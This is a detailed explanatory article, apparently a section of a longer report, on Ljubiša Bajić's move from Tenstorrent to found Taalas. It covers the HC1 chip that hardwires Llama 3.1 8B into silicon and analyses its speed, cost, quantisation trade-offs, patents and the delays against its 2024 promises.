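Bajić left Tenstorrent in two steps, which accounts often treat as one. The first came in January 2023, when he and Keller announced on LinkedIn that they had "decided to swap roles", as Keller put it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Jim Keller becomes CEO of AI chip company Tenstorrent*. Bajić wrote that technology had always been his passion and that he now needed to give it his "full focus".

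Keller became CEO and Bajić CTO. It is less clear who was president, because a company announcement that month lists Bajić as "President and CTO" and Keller as "President and CEO".

The second step came on 7 April 2023, when Tenstorrent announced that Bajić, whom it called co-founder and CTO, was stepping back from full-time work and would stay on as an adviser. The statement was mainly about Raja Koduri, the former AMD graphics executive, who was joining the board. The Information reported in 2024 that Bajić left in March 2023. Both dates can be right if he stopped work a few weeks before the company announced it. How long he remained an adviser is not documented.

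The Next Platform's 2026 article gives a different sequence, in which Tenstorrent brought Keller in during the autumn of 2022 and Bajić then decided to leave. This is wrong about Keller, who had been CTO since January 2021. The outlet's 2023 article, *Unleashing An Open Source Torrent On CPUs And AI Engines*, had the dates right. The error suggests that Bajić left as soon as Keller arrived, but they had worked together at Tenstorrent for more than two years.

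Tenstorrent said Bajić and Keller had swapped jobs because the organisation was growing. Bajić gave a similar reason, telling The Information that Keller was better at managing large teams. He had already told Cutress in 2021, well before he gave up the top job, that "big teams are actually hard" and that few people could manage 300 programmers working on the same code.

Tenstorrent's size is a better explanation for why Bajić stopped being chief executive than for why he left. Becoming CTO was supposed to free him to concentrate on technology, but he held the job full-time for less than three months. Tenstorrent said only that he planned "to pursue new projects" and continue working on the next generation of AI. Bajić said he looked forward to seeing the team take the company into its next era. Keller called him "a brilliant technologist" and said he was deeply grateful to him.

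Neither statement mentions a quarrel. Companies rarely announce one, so the two men may still have disagreed, but there is no evidence of a dispute. Bajić may have disliked the move into CPUs, or simply had enough after seven years. He may also have had the idea for Taalas before he left. Kostanic (2026), in *Inside AMD's $2.9B Deal for CEE Co-Founded Taalas*, quotes an investor who remembers him exploring it in 2023 but doesn't give a month.

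Lejla Bajić left Tenstorrent when her husband did, according to The Next Platform. Ignjatović's departure date is undocumented, but he was a co-founder of Taalas by August. Ljubiša Bajić took about six months off before starting Taalas, which fits a departure in March. Hamer and Trajković were not among its founders.

### Tenstorrent in late 2026

Tenstorrent has stuck with programmable chips and is now worth much more than when Bajić left. On 19 October 2026, it announced that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion, including the new money, which confirms the figure in Nova.rs. It was valued at $2.6 billion in its previous round, in 2024, according to *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (Dina, 2026). It has 1,150 employees, sells everything from single cards to racks of Galaxy servers, and licenses its designs to companies such as Samsung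 and LG. Its current AI chip, Blackhole, has up to 140 cores and about 32 gigabytes of external memory. Intel and Qualcomm each held talks about buying the company in 2026, but Keller said it chose to raise money instead. He still defends the general-purpose approach, and claimed in EE Times' *Jim Keller* that Galaxy servers with Blackhole chips can beat both GPUs and more specialised AI hardware.

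## Why did they give up general-purpose chips for chips that run one model?

The founders gave up programmable chips because they thought such chips wasted most of their time and electricity fetching weights from memory. A chip with the weights built in doesn't have to fetch them, but it can run only one model. This was a big change for Ljubiša Bajić, who was still arguing in 2022 for hardware that could adapt to new neural networks. When Taalas announced itself in March 2024, he criticised the industry for "simulating intelligence on general purpose computers" and wanted to cast intelligence "directly into silicon".

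Bajić starts from the fact that a model's weights don't change while people use it. He also argues that delay and cost are holding AI back, that moving weights around causes most of the delay and cost, and that being able to run any model takes up chip area and power.

The founders apparently ended up building single-model chips because of the memory they chose. Bajić told The Next Platform that they wanted to remove the barrier between memory and computation, and that mask ROM was basically the only way they could see to do it on a predictable schedule. He said they "quickly veered off into this ROM-based approach" and then found it was even better than they had thought. Mask ROM can't be rewritten after manufacture, so choosing it committed them to one model per chip.

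### Delay and cost

In his essay *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajić complains that coding assistants can take minutes to respond, which breaks a programmer's concentration. He also argues that AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, need responses within milliseconds.

Speed matters much less when a person is reading the answer. People read roughly five tokens per second, and an Nvidia H200 GPU already runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 230, according to Nvidia figures quoted by heise online. The delay becomes a problem when a model writes a lot of text that nobody reads, such as the pages of reasoning some models write before they answer. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 43 seconds at the H200's speed and 0.6 seconds at 17,000 tokens per second, the speed Taalas gives for its HC1 chip. An agent that writes code, tests it and tries again faces this wait many times, though a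 faster AI chip wouldn't shorten the tests themselves.

Bajić's main complaint about cost is that data centres full of GPUs need stacked memory, advanced packaging, liquid cooling and miles of cable. He blames much of this on the separation of memory from computation. He compares today's systems to ENIAC, the room-sized American computer of the 1940s, which gave way to smaller, cheaper machines that were easier to build.

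AI Central's *Hardwired* calls the comparison with ENIAC slightly premature, because ENIAC's successors improved for decades along a well-understood path, while nobody has shown how far Taalas's approach can go. The comparison also supports only Bajić's case for simple, cheap hardware, not his case for hardware that does only one job. Operators originally set up ENIAC for each new problem by hand, with cables and switches. Later computers kept their programs in memory and could change tasks quickly, which helped them spread.

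Taalas aimed for a 1,000-fold improvement in computing power and efficiency, which Bajić said in 2024 was needed to make AI available to everyone. By the time of the essay, he was claiming that the HC1 was nearly 10 times as fast as the best competing system, cost a twentieth as much to build and used a tenth of the power.

### How much bandwidth would a GPU need?

The strongest part of Bajić's argument is about memory bandwidth, and simple arithmetic shows why. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Nvidia's H200 can read 4.8 terabytes, or 4,800 gigabytes, from its memory each second. If it has to read every weight once for each token, one user can get at most

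4,800 ÷ 8 = 600 tokens per second

To reach 17,000 tokens per second in the same way, a GPU would need

17,000 × 8 = 136,000 gigabytes per second

That is 136 terabytes per second, as much as 28 H200s have between them. Storing the weights with fewer bits makes the task easier:

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Limit for one user on an H200 | Bandwidth needed for 17,000 tokens per second |
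|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 300 tokens per second | 272 TB per second |
| 8 | 8 GB | 600 tokens per second | 136 TB per second |
| 4 | 4 GB | 1,200 tokens per second | 68 TB per second |

The 4-bit row is the fairest comparison with the HC1, which stores its weights in a mix of 3 and 6 bits. Even in that row, the HC1 outperforms the H200 by a factor of 14.

Newer memory doesn't close that gap. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip reads 7 terabytes per second, according to heise online. That would raise the 8-bit limit to only 875 tokens per second.

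Using 28 GPUs together wouldn't work well either. The usual way to speed up one user's answer is to give each GPU a slice of every layer, but the GPUs then have to combine their partial results about twice per layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each token requires about 64 exchanges. At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds, which leaves less than a microsecond per exchange. An exchange between GPUs generally takes several microseconds.

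### What the calculation leaves out

The limit of 600 tokens applies to one user. With batching, 32 users could share each reading of the weights, and the same H200 could in theory produce

600 × 32 = 19,200 tokens per second

in total. Nvidia has published a figure of about 12,000 for an H200 running Llama 2 13B, an older and larger model, for many users at once. With only 8 billion weights to read, the GPU might reach 19,000.

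The HC1 is about 74 times as fast as the H200 for a single user, but its total output may be no higher if it serves one user at a time. It would still use less electricity, since its card draws about 200 watts and an H200 can draw 700.

The HC1 can run economically without grouping users together, so it largely avoids the trade-off between speed and cost that GPU operators face. This helps most with work that has to be fast. For jobs that can run overnight, such as summarising a million documents, total output and cost matter more than how soon each summary arrives.

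GPUs can also produce more than one token per reading of the weights, through a method called speculative decoding:

1. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all the guesses together, which takes one reading of its weights.
3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with the large model's own choice.

If the small model makes four guesses and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, one reading produces an average of

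1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies. This would raise the 8-bit limit from 600 to about 2,000 tokens per second, though the time spent guessing would lower that figure. The answers don't get worse, because the large model checks every token. The GPU would still be more than eight times slower than the HC1.

The calculation also ignores the record of the conversation so far, which a GPU has to read along with the weights. This extra reading lowers the limit in a long conversation.

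### Why not use fast rewritable memory?

The founders already knew another way to keep weights close to the arithmetic, because Tenstorrent's chips used SRAM. Bajić describes the choice between SRAM and DRAM, the memory inside HBM, as a paradox. SRAM can sit on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits, but it takes up far more room than DRAM. DRAM is dense and cheap, but manufacturers can't make it with the same process as computing chips, so it has to sit outside the processor.

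A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so a 4-bit weight takes 24. For 8 billion weights, that comes to

8 billion × 24 = 192 billion transistors

before any arithmetic circuits. The whole HC1 has 53 billion. According to Bajić, Taalas's ROM can store a 4-bit weight and do its multiplication with a single transistor, which would bring the total for the weights down to 8 billion.

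The American company Cerebras solves the space problem by making its chip as large as an entire wafer. AI Central lists the chip's SRAM at 44 gigabytes, enough to hold Llama 3.1 8B nearly three times over at 16 bits per weight, and the chip can still load other models. But heise online reported that the hardware is enormous and uses 15 kilowatts.

Cerebras's results also show that faster memory alone wouldn't give a programmable chip the HC1's speed. The company rates its memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, far more than the 272 required at 16 bits (see the table), yet its service ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1,936 tokens per second for each user. Once the weights arrive quickly enough, other delays must limit the speed, such as moving intermediate results across the wafer and coordinating thousands of cores. A commercial service may also run below the hardware's top speed to save money.

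### What flexibility costs

Taalas calls the extra area, power and effort needed for a chip to be able to run any model the "programmability tax", according to AI Central. Bajić used to think this overhead was small. At Tenstorrent, he put the processors that made each core programmable at less than 5 percent of its area. That figure left out other hardware that flexibility requires, including rewritable memory, a network to move weights, and multipliers that can handle any pair of numbers.

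The multipliers show how much a designer can save once the weights are fixed. A general multiplier has to be ready for any weight. If the weight is always 5, the chip can use a simpler method, because

5 × x = 4 × x + x

In binary, multiplying by 4 means shifting the digits two places to the left, which fixed wiring can do without extra circuitry. One addition then replaces the multiplication. If the weight is always 0, the chip needs no circuit for it. Taalas hasn't disclosed its method, which Bajić calls "a clever trick", but a programmable chip can't make this kind of saving.

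AI Central estimates, without giving a source, that modern AI chips spend about 90 percent of their energy moving data. The true figure depends heavily on how many users the chip serves each time it reads the model's weights, so it should be much higher for a chip serving one person than for one serving a hundred.

A chip for one model also needs far less software. Taalas has only one engineer working on software, part-time. In his published explanations, Bajić doesn't cite the software problems that delayed Grayskull as a reason for the change, but they probably made him less willing to build another programmable chip.

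### The objection that models go out of date

The obvious problem with a chip that runs one model is that developers replace their models quickly. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) argues that leading models come out every few months, so a Taalas chip "starts aging the day it works". The HC1 is built to run Llama 3.1 8B and has almost no other use once customers stop wanting that model.

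Bajić agrees that the risk kept others away. He said that everyone thought AI was changing too fast for such a chip, but "we wanted to see what's hiding in that corner" (quoted in ashkrit, 2026, *Mechanical Sympathy 2.0*).

He has two main replies. One is that Taalas says it needs only two months to make a chip for a new model, because it changes just 2 of the roughly 100 layers, by Futurum's count. Ashkrit traces the idea to the structured ASICs of the early 2000s, chips with standard transistors that manufacturers adapted to each customer by changing some of the wiring. Making a modern processor from bare silicon takes longer than two months, so the factory probably has to stock partly finished wafers and add the last layers when a new model arrives.

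Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noted that Taalas was leaving the switch to 4-bit weights to its next generation of chips, and presumed that new models had "quite a long lead time". The HC1 came out 19 months after Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, but Taalas was also developing the underlying chip, so the gap isn't a fair test of the two-month claim. The launch gave no evidence for the claim either, since only a second model on the same chip could test it.

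Bajić also replied that customers don't always want the newest model. He said the economics work if a customer keeps a model for about three months or more, according to TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026). The article summarizes an interview and misspells his name, so it may not reflect his exact words. He pointed out that OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 model still had a lot of paying users and that people complained when the company retired GPT-4o.

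A company that has trained a model further on its own documents, built software around it and checked its answers has to repeat much of that work if it switches to another. AI Central argues that businesses therefore keep the same version for months or years, however often new ones appear. Ashkrit thinks many use models that are already 6 to 12 months old, but neither source gives survey data.

These examples don't prove that customers would buy a chip for one model. A company that uses GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service can switch models at any time, but one that has bought HC1 cards has paid up front to keep using one model. The complaints about GPT-4o also show that a provider can retire a model that users want to keep. Owning a chip that runs the model would protect them from that, but only if OpenAI had let Taalas manufacture it.

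Customers can make some changes without a new chip. The HC1 supports low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights that sit in rewritable memory and adjust the model's results. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical table of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter replaces the full table of possible changes with two narrow ones, perhaps 16 numbers wide:

2 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 131,000 numbers

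That is less than 1 percent of the original. An adapter can fit the model to a company's writing style or a specialised task, but it can't make Llama 3.1 a much better model.

### How long would a chip have to last?

Taalas hasn't published what it costs to put a new model on a chip. Paresh Kharya, its vice president of products, told The Next Platform only that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip "in reasonable volumes". By that ratio, customising a chip for a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $5 million.

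The time a chip takes to pay for itself is roughly

months = (cost per card + one-off cost ÷ number of cards) ÷ monthly earnings per card

The following figures are assumptions, chosen to give a rough idea:

- A new model has a one-off cost of $5 million for masks, engineering and testing.
- Each card costs $4,000 to make and install.
- A card writes 17,000 tokens per second in total and is busy 30 percent of the time.
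- It draws 250 watts around the clock, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The $4,000 is in line with Taalas's own claim that the HC1 costs 0.75 cents per million tokens. A card running at full speed all year would generate about 536 billion tokens, which would cost about $4,000 at that rate.

At 30 percent use, a card writes 13.2 billion tokens a month. Its earnings depend on what customers would otherwise pay. AI Central gives about 2 cents per million tokens as the cost on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and 6 cents as the price at Groq, a maker of fast inference chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives 10 cents as Cerebras's price. After paying for electricity, the cards would break even in the following times:

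| Price per million tokens | 1,000 cards | 10,000 cards | 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 37 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 6 cents | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 cents | 7 months | 3.5 months | 3 months |

On these assumptions, Bajić's three months is possible only if customers pay extra for speed and the cards sell in very large numbers. A customer who doesn't need the speed has no reason to pay much more than the cost of a GPU, and the chip then needs well over a year. The model also has to stay in demand two months longer than the table shows, because it ages while the factory makes the cards. If the cards are busy only 15 percent of the time, every figure roughly doubles.

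Such a small model makes it hard to reach large numbers of cards. If each person uses 10,000 tokens a day, 1,000 cards could serve 44 million people, and 100,000 could serve 4.4 billion, more than half of humanity. AI agents use far more tokens than people do, so demand could grow quickly, but a company with one popular product might need only a few hundred cards. Recovering the one-off cost would then take much longer unless Taalas could spread it over several customers using the same model.

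Bigger models need more cards and cost more to prepare. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. Kharya said the next generation of chips would hold up to 20 billion each, so R1 would need about 34. Each chip would hold a different part of the model and presumably need its own pair of custom metal layers, so a customer would pay for up to 34 sets of masks. The Kaitchup reports Taalas's simulation-based estimate for R1 as 7.6 cents per million tokens, ten times the figure for Llama 3.1 8B.

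Published comparisons also tend to favour Taalas. The Kaitchup, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, calls the HC1 13 times cheaper than Cerebras. But it compares Taalas's claimed cost with the price Cerebras charges, which has to cover staff, idle time and any profit. The cost on a Blackwell GPU is less than three times Taalas's figure. A buyer has to weigh that useful saving against the GPU's ability to go on running other models for years.

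### What had changed since Tenstorrent

Bajić believed at both companies that AI needed a dramatic improvement rather than a slightly better chip. The time and energy needed to move data also remained a basic problem, which Tenstorrent had tried to avoid by using SRAM.

Tenstorrent had demonstrated Grayskull with BERT, which processes text but isn't designed to generate it. By 2023, the important models did both, which made memory bandwidth matter far more. They also had billions of weights, too many to fit in the SRAM on a Tenstorrent chip. The case for removing the memory barrier was therefore much stronger than when Bajić designed Grayskull.

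Model designs had also become more predictable. At Tenstorrent, Bajić wanted small processors in every core because the next network might include a calculation that nobody had planned for. Since then, most language models have come to use variations of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A new version of Llama has new weights and sometimes a modified structure, but much of the calculation is the same, so it is easier to reuse most of a chip and change only its layers that hold the weights.

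The founders didn't rely entirely on transformers remaining in use. In 2024, Taalas said its automated design process would work for several other kinds of model, including the diffusion models that generate images. Tenstorrent's chips could adapt to new kinds of network, whereas Taalas wanted to adapt by designing and manufacturing new chips. That is slower and depends on a factory, but each chip can leave out the hardware needed for flexibility.

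Demand had also shifted towards inference. Tenstorrent designed Grayskull for both training and inference, and training needs weights that can change. According to Futurum, AMD said in 2026 that inference had overtaken training as the largest AI workload. The founders couldn't have known this in August 2023, but ChatGPT had come out nine months earlier and made it much easier to imagine millions of people using the same model every day.

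New releases had not slowed enough to remove the main risk. The Next Platform argued in February 2026 that the time between major models was getting longer, but that October Nexithon Technologies still described a market in which models changed every few months. Bajić had decided that a large enough improvement in speed and cost would justify the risk, and that a small team could test this cheaply.

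## What did Taalas build, and did it perform as promised?

Taalas built a chip called the HC1, which runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, far faster than any rival the company compared it with. But the HC1 appeared almost a year later than planned, its answers are worse than those of the same model on a GPU, and Taalas offered it as a demonstration. When AMD agreed to buy the company, Taalas was still planning the larger models that would make the approach more useful.

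### The chip and the card

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the HC1 in its 6-nanometre process. At 815 square millimetres, the chip is close to the largest that TSMC's machines can print in one piece. Nvidia's H200 is almost the same size. It is made with a newer process that fits 80 billion transistors on the chip, compared with 53 billion on the HC1, so better manufacturing can't explain the HC1's speed.

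The chip is mounted on a card that plugs into a standard server expansion slot. Bajić told The Next Platform that the card draws about 200 watts, while The Kaitchup gives about 250. The higher figure may include a share of the rest of the server, because a machine with ten cards and two ordinary processors draws 2,500 watts. Air cooling is sufficient.

### How a token passes through the HC1

Taalas keeps the exact circuits secret. But its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, described the two main parts to The Next Platform. One is a "mask ROM recall fabric", which holds the model, and the other is an "SRAM recall fabric" for everything that changes. Together with the known structure of Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a fair outline of what happens:

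1. Software turns the user's text into tokens and sends them to the card.
2. The chip looks up a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the token.
3. The numbers enter the first of the model's 32 layers. The chip multiplies them by the weights in the mask ROM and adds up the products on the spot.
4. In a part of each layer called attention, the chip compares the new token with the earlier ones. It keeps a record of those, the KV cache, in SRAM.
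5. If the customer has loaded a LoRA adapter, the chip also runs the numbers through the adapter's small tables of extra weights in SRAM and adds the result.
6. After the last layer, the chip scores each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The system picks one and starts again from step 2.

At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds to generate, or about 1.8 microseconds for each of the 32 layers. While a token is in one layer, the ROM for the other 31 is idle for that user. Processing other users' tokens in those layers at the same time could perhaps raise the chip's total output, but the published speed is for one user.

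The KV cache limits how long a conversation can be. For every token, Llama 3.1 8B has to keep two sets of numbers in each layer:

2 × 32 layers × 1,024 = 65,536 numbers

If each number takes 8 bits and each bit of SRAM takes six transistors, a conversation of 2,000 tokens needs

65,536 × 2,000 × 8 × 6 ≈ 6.3 billion transistors

That would fit on the HC1. The model can handle about 128,000 tokens when it runs on a GPU, but a cache that long would need around 400 billion transistors, more than seven times the chip's total. Bajić wrote that customers can set the context length, but only within the available SRAM.

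### One transistor per weight

Bajić's boldest technical claim is that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it. A circuit that multiplies even small numbers normally needs many transistors. He told The Next Platform that the method is "fully digital" and wouldn't explain it further.

*Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding*, a Taalas patent application, suggests how the company's chip may work. It describes multipliers that many weights share, memory cells that store addresses, and a circuit that uses each address to select one of the multipliers' results. The application appears in Trea's *Lejla Bajic*, a list of patents and applications that name her as an inventor.

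The idea relies on 4-bit weights having only 16 possible values. Each number entering a layer is multiplied by thousands of weights, but this can produce only 16 different products. The chip can compute those 16 products once and put each on its own wire. Each weight's transistor then connects to the wire with the right product. If the incoming number is 3 and the weight is 5, the transistor connects to the wire that carries 15. The factory makes that connection in the metal layers, so the weight is stored only as a connection between two wires.

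For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the usual method takes

4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million multiplications

while sharing the products takes

4,096 × 16 ≈ 65,500

which is 256 times fewer. The saving shrinks quickly as weights get longer. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so the chip would need 256 products for every incoming number and a way for each weight to reach all of them.

If the HC1 works like this, the single transistor selects a product that another circuit has already calculated. The chip must still add thousands of these products for every result, and Bajić doesn't count the adders. Eight billion weights at one transistor each would account for only about 15 percent of the HC1's transistors.

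His 4-bit figure also doesn't quite match the HC1. He wrote that the chip's basic number format has 3 bits and that its weights mix 3 and 6 bits. The 4-bit figure may describe what the ROM can do, or what Taalas planned for its next generation.

### What can change after manufacture

xpu.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* (2026) explains how the founders may have left some flexibility in the design. In this account, the ROM doesn't always store a weight itself. It may store the weight's position in a short list of values, called a codebook, which sits in rewritable memory. With 3 bits, the list has eight entries. A customer could load new values after manufacture, and every weight that points to a changed entry would change with it.

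The title of another Taalas application, *Hardware implemented codebook pointers*, supports this explanation. xpu.pub expects the codebooks to let a chip run later versions of the model it was built for, such as the smaller updates that follow a major release. That seems optimistic, because retraining moves each weight by a different amount, whereas changing a codebook entry moves all the weights that share it together. Adapters can make more precise changes, but they are small.

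xpu.pub also describes layer maps, settings that the chip loads when it starts and that control the switches between its standard blocks. They would help Taalas reuse the same base chip for models with somewhat different structures.

### The founders' patents

The Next Platform found at least 14 Taalas patent applications under Ljubiša Bajić's name. Trea lists Lejla Bajić on four, which the patent office published between January and July 2025. One covers a read-only memory that stores several bits in each cell. The circuit identifies the stored value by comparing the cell's signal with several reference levels.

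*Computing architecture with model core and fine-tuning portion* is the most revealing. It proposes storing a large model in "dense but noisy memory", which doesn't always return exactly the right values, and then training a small rewritable part of the chip to make up for the errors. The manufacturer could train this part separately for each chip during final testing. Users of the discussion site Tildes quoted from the document in *Chat Jimmy a nearly instantaneous AI chatbot*.

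This is hard to reconcile with a "fully digital" design, since digital memory normally returns exactly what the designers put in. The founders may have patented a denser alternative that they didn't use, as companies often do. The applications are better evidence of what the founders considered than of what is in the HC1.

Taalas has also tried to patent a new kind of rewritable memory. The application proposes storing data in loops of inverters, tiny circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. According to Prosecution Insights' *Integrated Random Access Memory Using Inverter Loops*, the US patent office rejected 14 of its 20 claims in January 2026, mostly because earlier patents described similar loops. The examiner was willing to allow the other six if Taalas rewrote them. Those six cover techniques that include reading a value from the width of a pulse and running the memory at a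 lower voltage than the rest of the processor. Taalas replied in May.

The application goes back to a preliminary filing of 20 July 2023, so technical work had started before the company's official founding that August.

### How fast is it, and who measured?

Taalas ran the HC1's speed test itself. The test used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, according to Taalas' *Products*, and the figures for competing hardware came from three sources. Notebookcheck's *Taalas HC1* (2026) gives exact results for the HC1 and Nvidia's B200, and The Kaitchup gives approximate ones for Cerebras and Groq.

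| Hardware running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second per user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm |
| Groq | about 600 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | Taalas |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia |

The comparison favours Taalas. The company measured its own chip in its own laboratory, while Artificial Analysis tests services while other customers are using them. The HC1 also stores its weights with fewer bits than rivals normally use. Taalas also had little reason to get the most out of the B200. That GPU can read about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, which should allow up to 500 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, about 1.4 times what Taalas measured on it.

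None of this comes close to explaining the gap. A B200 running at 500 tokens per second would still be about 34 times slower than the HC1. The HC1's lead over Cerebras is smaller, at eight to nine times, and could grow or shrink in longer conversations, which the test did not cover.

Outsiders could try the chip through a public chatbot, Chat Jimmy. One Tildes user got an answer in 0.018 seconds, at a displayed speed of 15,623 tokens per second. That works out to about 280 tokens, which would take most people nearly a minute to read. The same user's own computer ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights at 109 tokens per second, 144 times slower. A user of the programmers' forum Hacker News reported about 16,000 tokens per second and called it "stunningly fast".

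These results are within about 10 percent of the company's claim, but they aren't independent measurements. The Tildes user copied the speed from Taalas's own display, and nobody can time 18 milliseconds by hand. The demonstration proves that the chip works and that whole answers appear at once. In August 2026, Futurum still described the speed as a company figure that had not yet been independently validated.

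### What the speed costs in quality

The HC1's answers are worse than those of the same model on a GPU because Taalas stored the weights with so few bits. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values, so the designers have to round each original weight to the nearest of them. If weights lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted values are evenly spaced, the largest rounding errors are:

| Bits per weight | Possible values | Largest rounding error |
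|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.02 |

Real methods place the values more cleverly, but the pattern is the same. Mixing 3-bit and 6-bit weights presumably let Taalas keep more detail where errors would do the most harm. It also cut the model from 16 gigabytes to between 3 and 6.

Bajić acknowledged "some quality degradations". The Kaitchup says more bluntly that the quantisation "clearly impacts model quality". Its author worked on evaluation and quantisation for Taalas as a contractor, so he knew the results and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Neither he nor Bajić gives a test score, so it is impossible to judge how much quality the chip lost. AI Central reports that heise online's evaluation raised concerns about tasks more demanding than casual conversation.

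The loss of quality matters more on the HC1 than it would on a GPU, where the operator can load a more precise copy of the model if the answers aren't good enough. An adapter may recover some of the quality, but better weights require a new chip.

Bajić explained that the industry had no standard low-precision formats when the design began, so Taalas created its own. The second generation, HC2, is meant to use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers. The Kaitchup considers better quantisation the easy part of the remaining work. That is plausible because engineers have a lot of experience with 4-bit models on GPUs.

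### The 2024 promises

When Taalas announced itself in March 2024, it planned to tape out its first chip in the third quarter of that year and get it to customers in early 2025. Evertiq's *AI-to-silicon startup Taalas raises $50m in two rounds* describes the third-quarter milestone as an unveiling and the early 2025 milestone as the start of commercial sales.

| | Plan or claim in March 2024 | Position in February 2026 |
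|---|---|---|
| First chip | Third quarter of 2024 | Shown on 19 February 2026 |
| Availability | First quarter of 2025 | Public chatbot, and a beta service for approved developers |
| Speed | One chip outperforms a small GPU data centre | Nearly 10 times the fastest rival, for one user |
| Cost | A path to a 1,000-fold improvement | 20 times cheaper to build |

The HC1 appeared almost 11 months after the end of the quarter in which customers were supposed to have it. Taalas hasn't explained the delay. If manufacturing took the half-year that the original schedule allowed, the chip went to the factory in the middle of 2025, about a year late. It is also possible that an earlier version failed.

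The HC1 that arrived in February 2026 was a "technology demonstrator", a term both Taalas and heise online used, rather than the commercial product that Evertiq described. Notebookcheck reported at the end of March that the company had still announced neither a price nor a date for general availability.

The claim about a small data centre depends on how one measures performance. The HC1 beats GPUs on speed for a single user, because adding more GPUs wouldn't bring that speed anywhere near 17,000 tokens per second. But one H200 serving many users can roughly match the HC1's total output.

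Taalas never firmly promised a 1,000-fold improvement for its first chip. In 2024, it said its approach was "opening the way" to such an improvement in cost. In January 2026, its home page, *The Model is The Computer*, still presented a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency as the goal. The launch essay a month later made more modest claims of a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the build cost.

Energy use gives one way to check how far Taalas got. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing speed by power gives the number of tokens per joule:

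- **HC1:** 16,960 ÷ 200 ≈ 85
- **H200 serving one user:** 230 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.33
- **H200 serving many users:** 12,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 17

The HC1 is therefore about 260 times as efficient as an H200 serving one user, but only about five times as efficient as one serving many. Even the fivefold figure favors Taalas, because Nvidia's figure of 12,000 is for an older and larger model. An operator with enough customers to keep a GPU busy would see a useful improvement, but far less than 1,000-fold.

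The claim of a tenth of the power is also unclear. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) presents it as a comparison with the H200, but a 200-watt card uses more than a quarter of that GPU's 700 watts. Bajić may have been comparing complete systems.

There is even less evidence on cost. Zuhair reported in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon* that Taalas had achieved the 20-fold saving, but the company gave no breakdown. dust42 estimated that the silicon would cost about $20 per billion weights, or $160 for the HC1. That leaves out the card, testing and masks, but it makes a large saving believable, since the HC1 also needs no HBM.

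### A small team

Bajić wrote that 24 people had produced the chip for $30 million, out of more than $200 million that investors had provided. The Next Platform counted 25 employees, most of them engineers from AMD, Apple, Google, Nvidia and Tenstorrent. Many had worked together for over 20 years.

The Taalas team designed everything themselves and laid out many of the transistors by hand, which Bajić called "a throwback to the 1970s". Hand layout makes sense for this chip because a one-transistor memory cell repeats billions of times, so making the cell slightly smaller saves a lot of space.

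The headcount leaves out the experienced outside partners that Bajić said Taalas relied on, and the people at TSMC who helped develop its manufacturing process. The budget also looks less unusual given that Bajić had already shown at Tenstorrent that a small team could make a chip cheaply. Tenstorrent spent $40 million on three early chips.

### DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips

Taalas also published figures for DeepSeek R1, saying the 671-billion-weight model would run at about 12,000 tokens per second per user on roughly 30 chips. The Next Platform guessed that "it took around 35 cards" to run R1, which sounds as if Taalas had built the system.

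It was a simulation. The Kaitchup labels it as one, and the capacity of the chips confirms this. An HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so R1 would need

671 ÷ 8 ≈ 84 chips

A system of 30 to 35 chips requires the larger capacity of the second generation. In February 2026, Taalas planned to deploy that generation the following winter.

The plan is to divide R1 by layers, a method called pipeline parallelism. The model has 61 layers, so each of 30 chips would hold about two. The first chip processes a token and passes the result to the second, and so on. The last chip produces the next token, which goes back to the first.

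The chips would exchange little data. R1 represents a token with 7,168 numbers between layers, or about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. At 12,000 tokens per second, each connection would carry

14 kilobytes × 12,000 ≈ 170 megabytes per second

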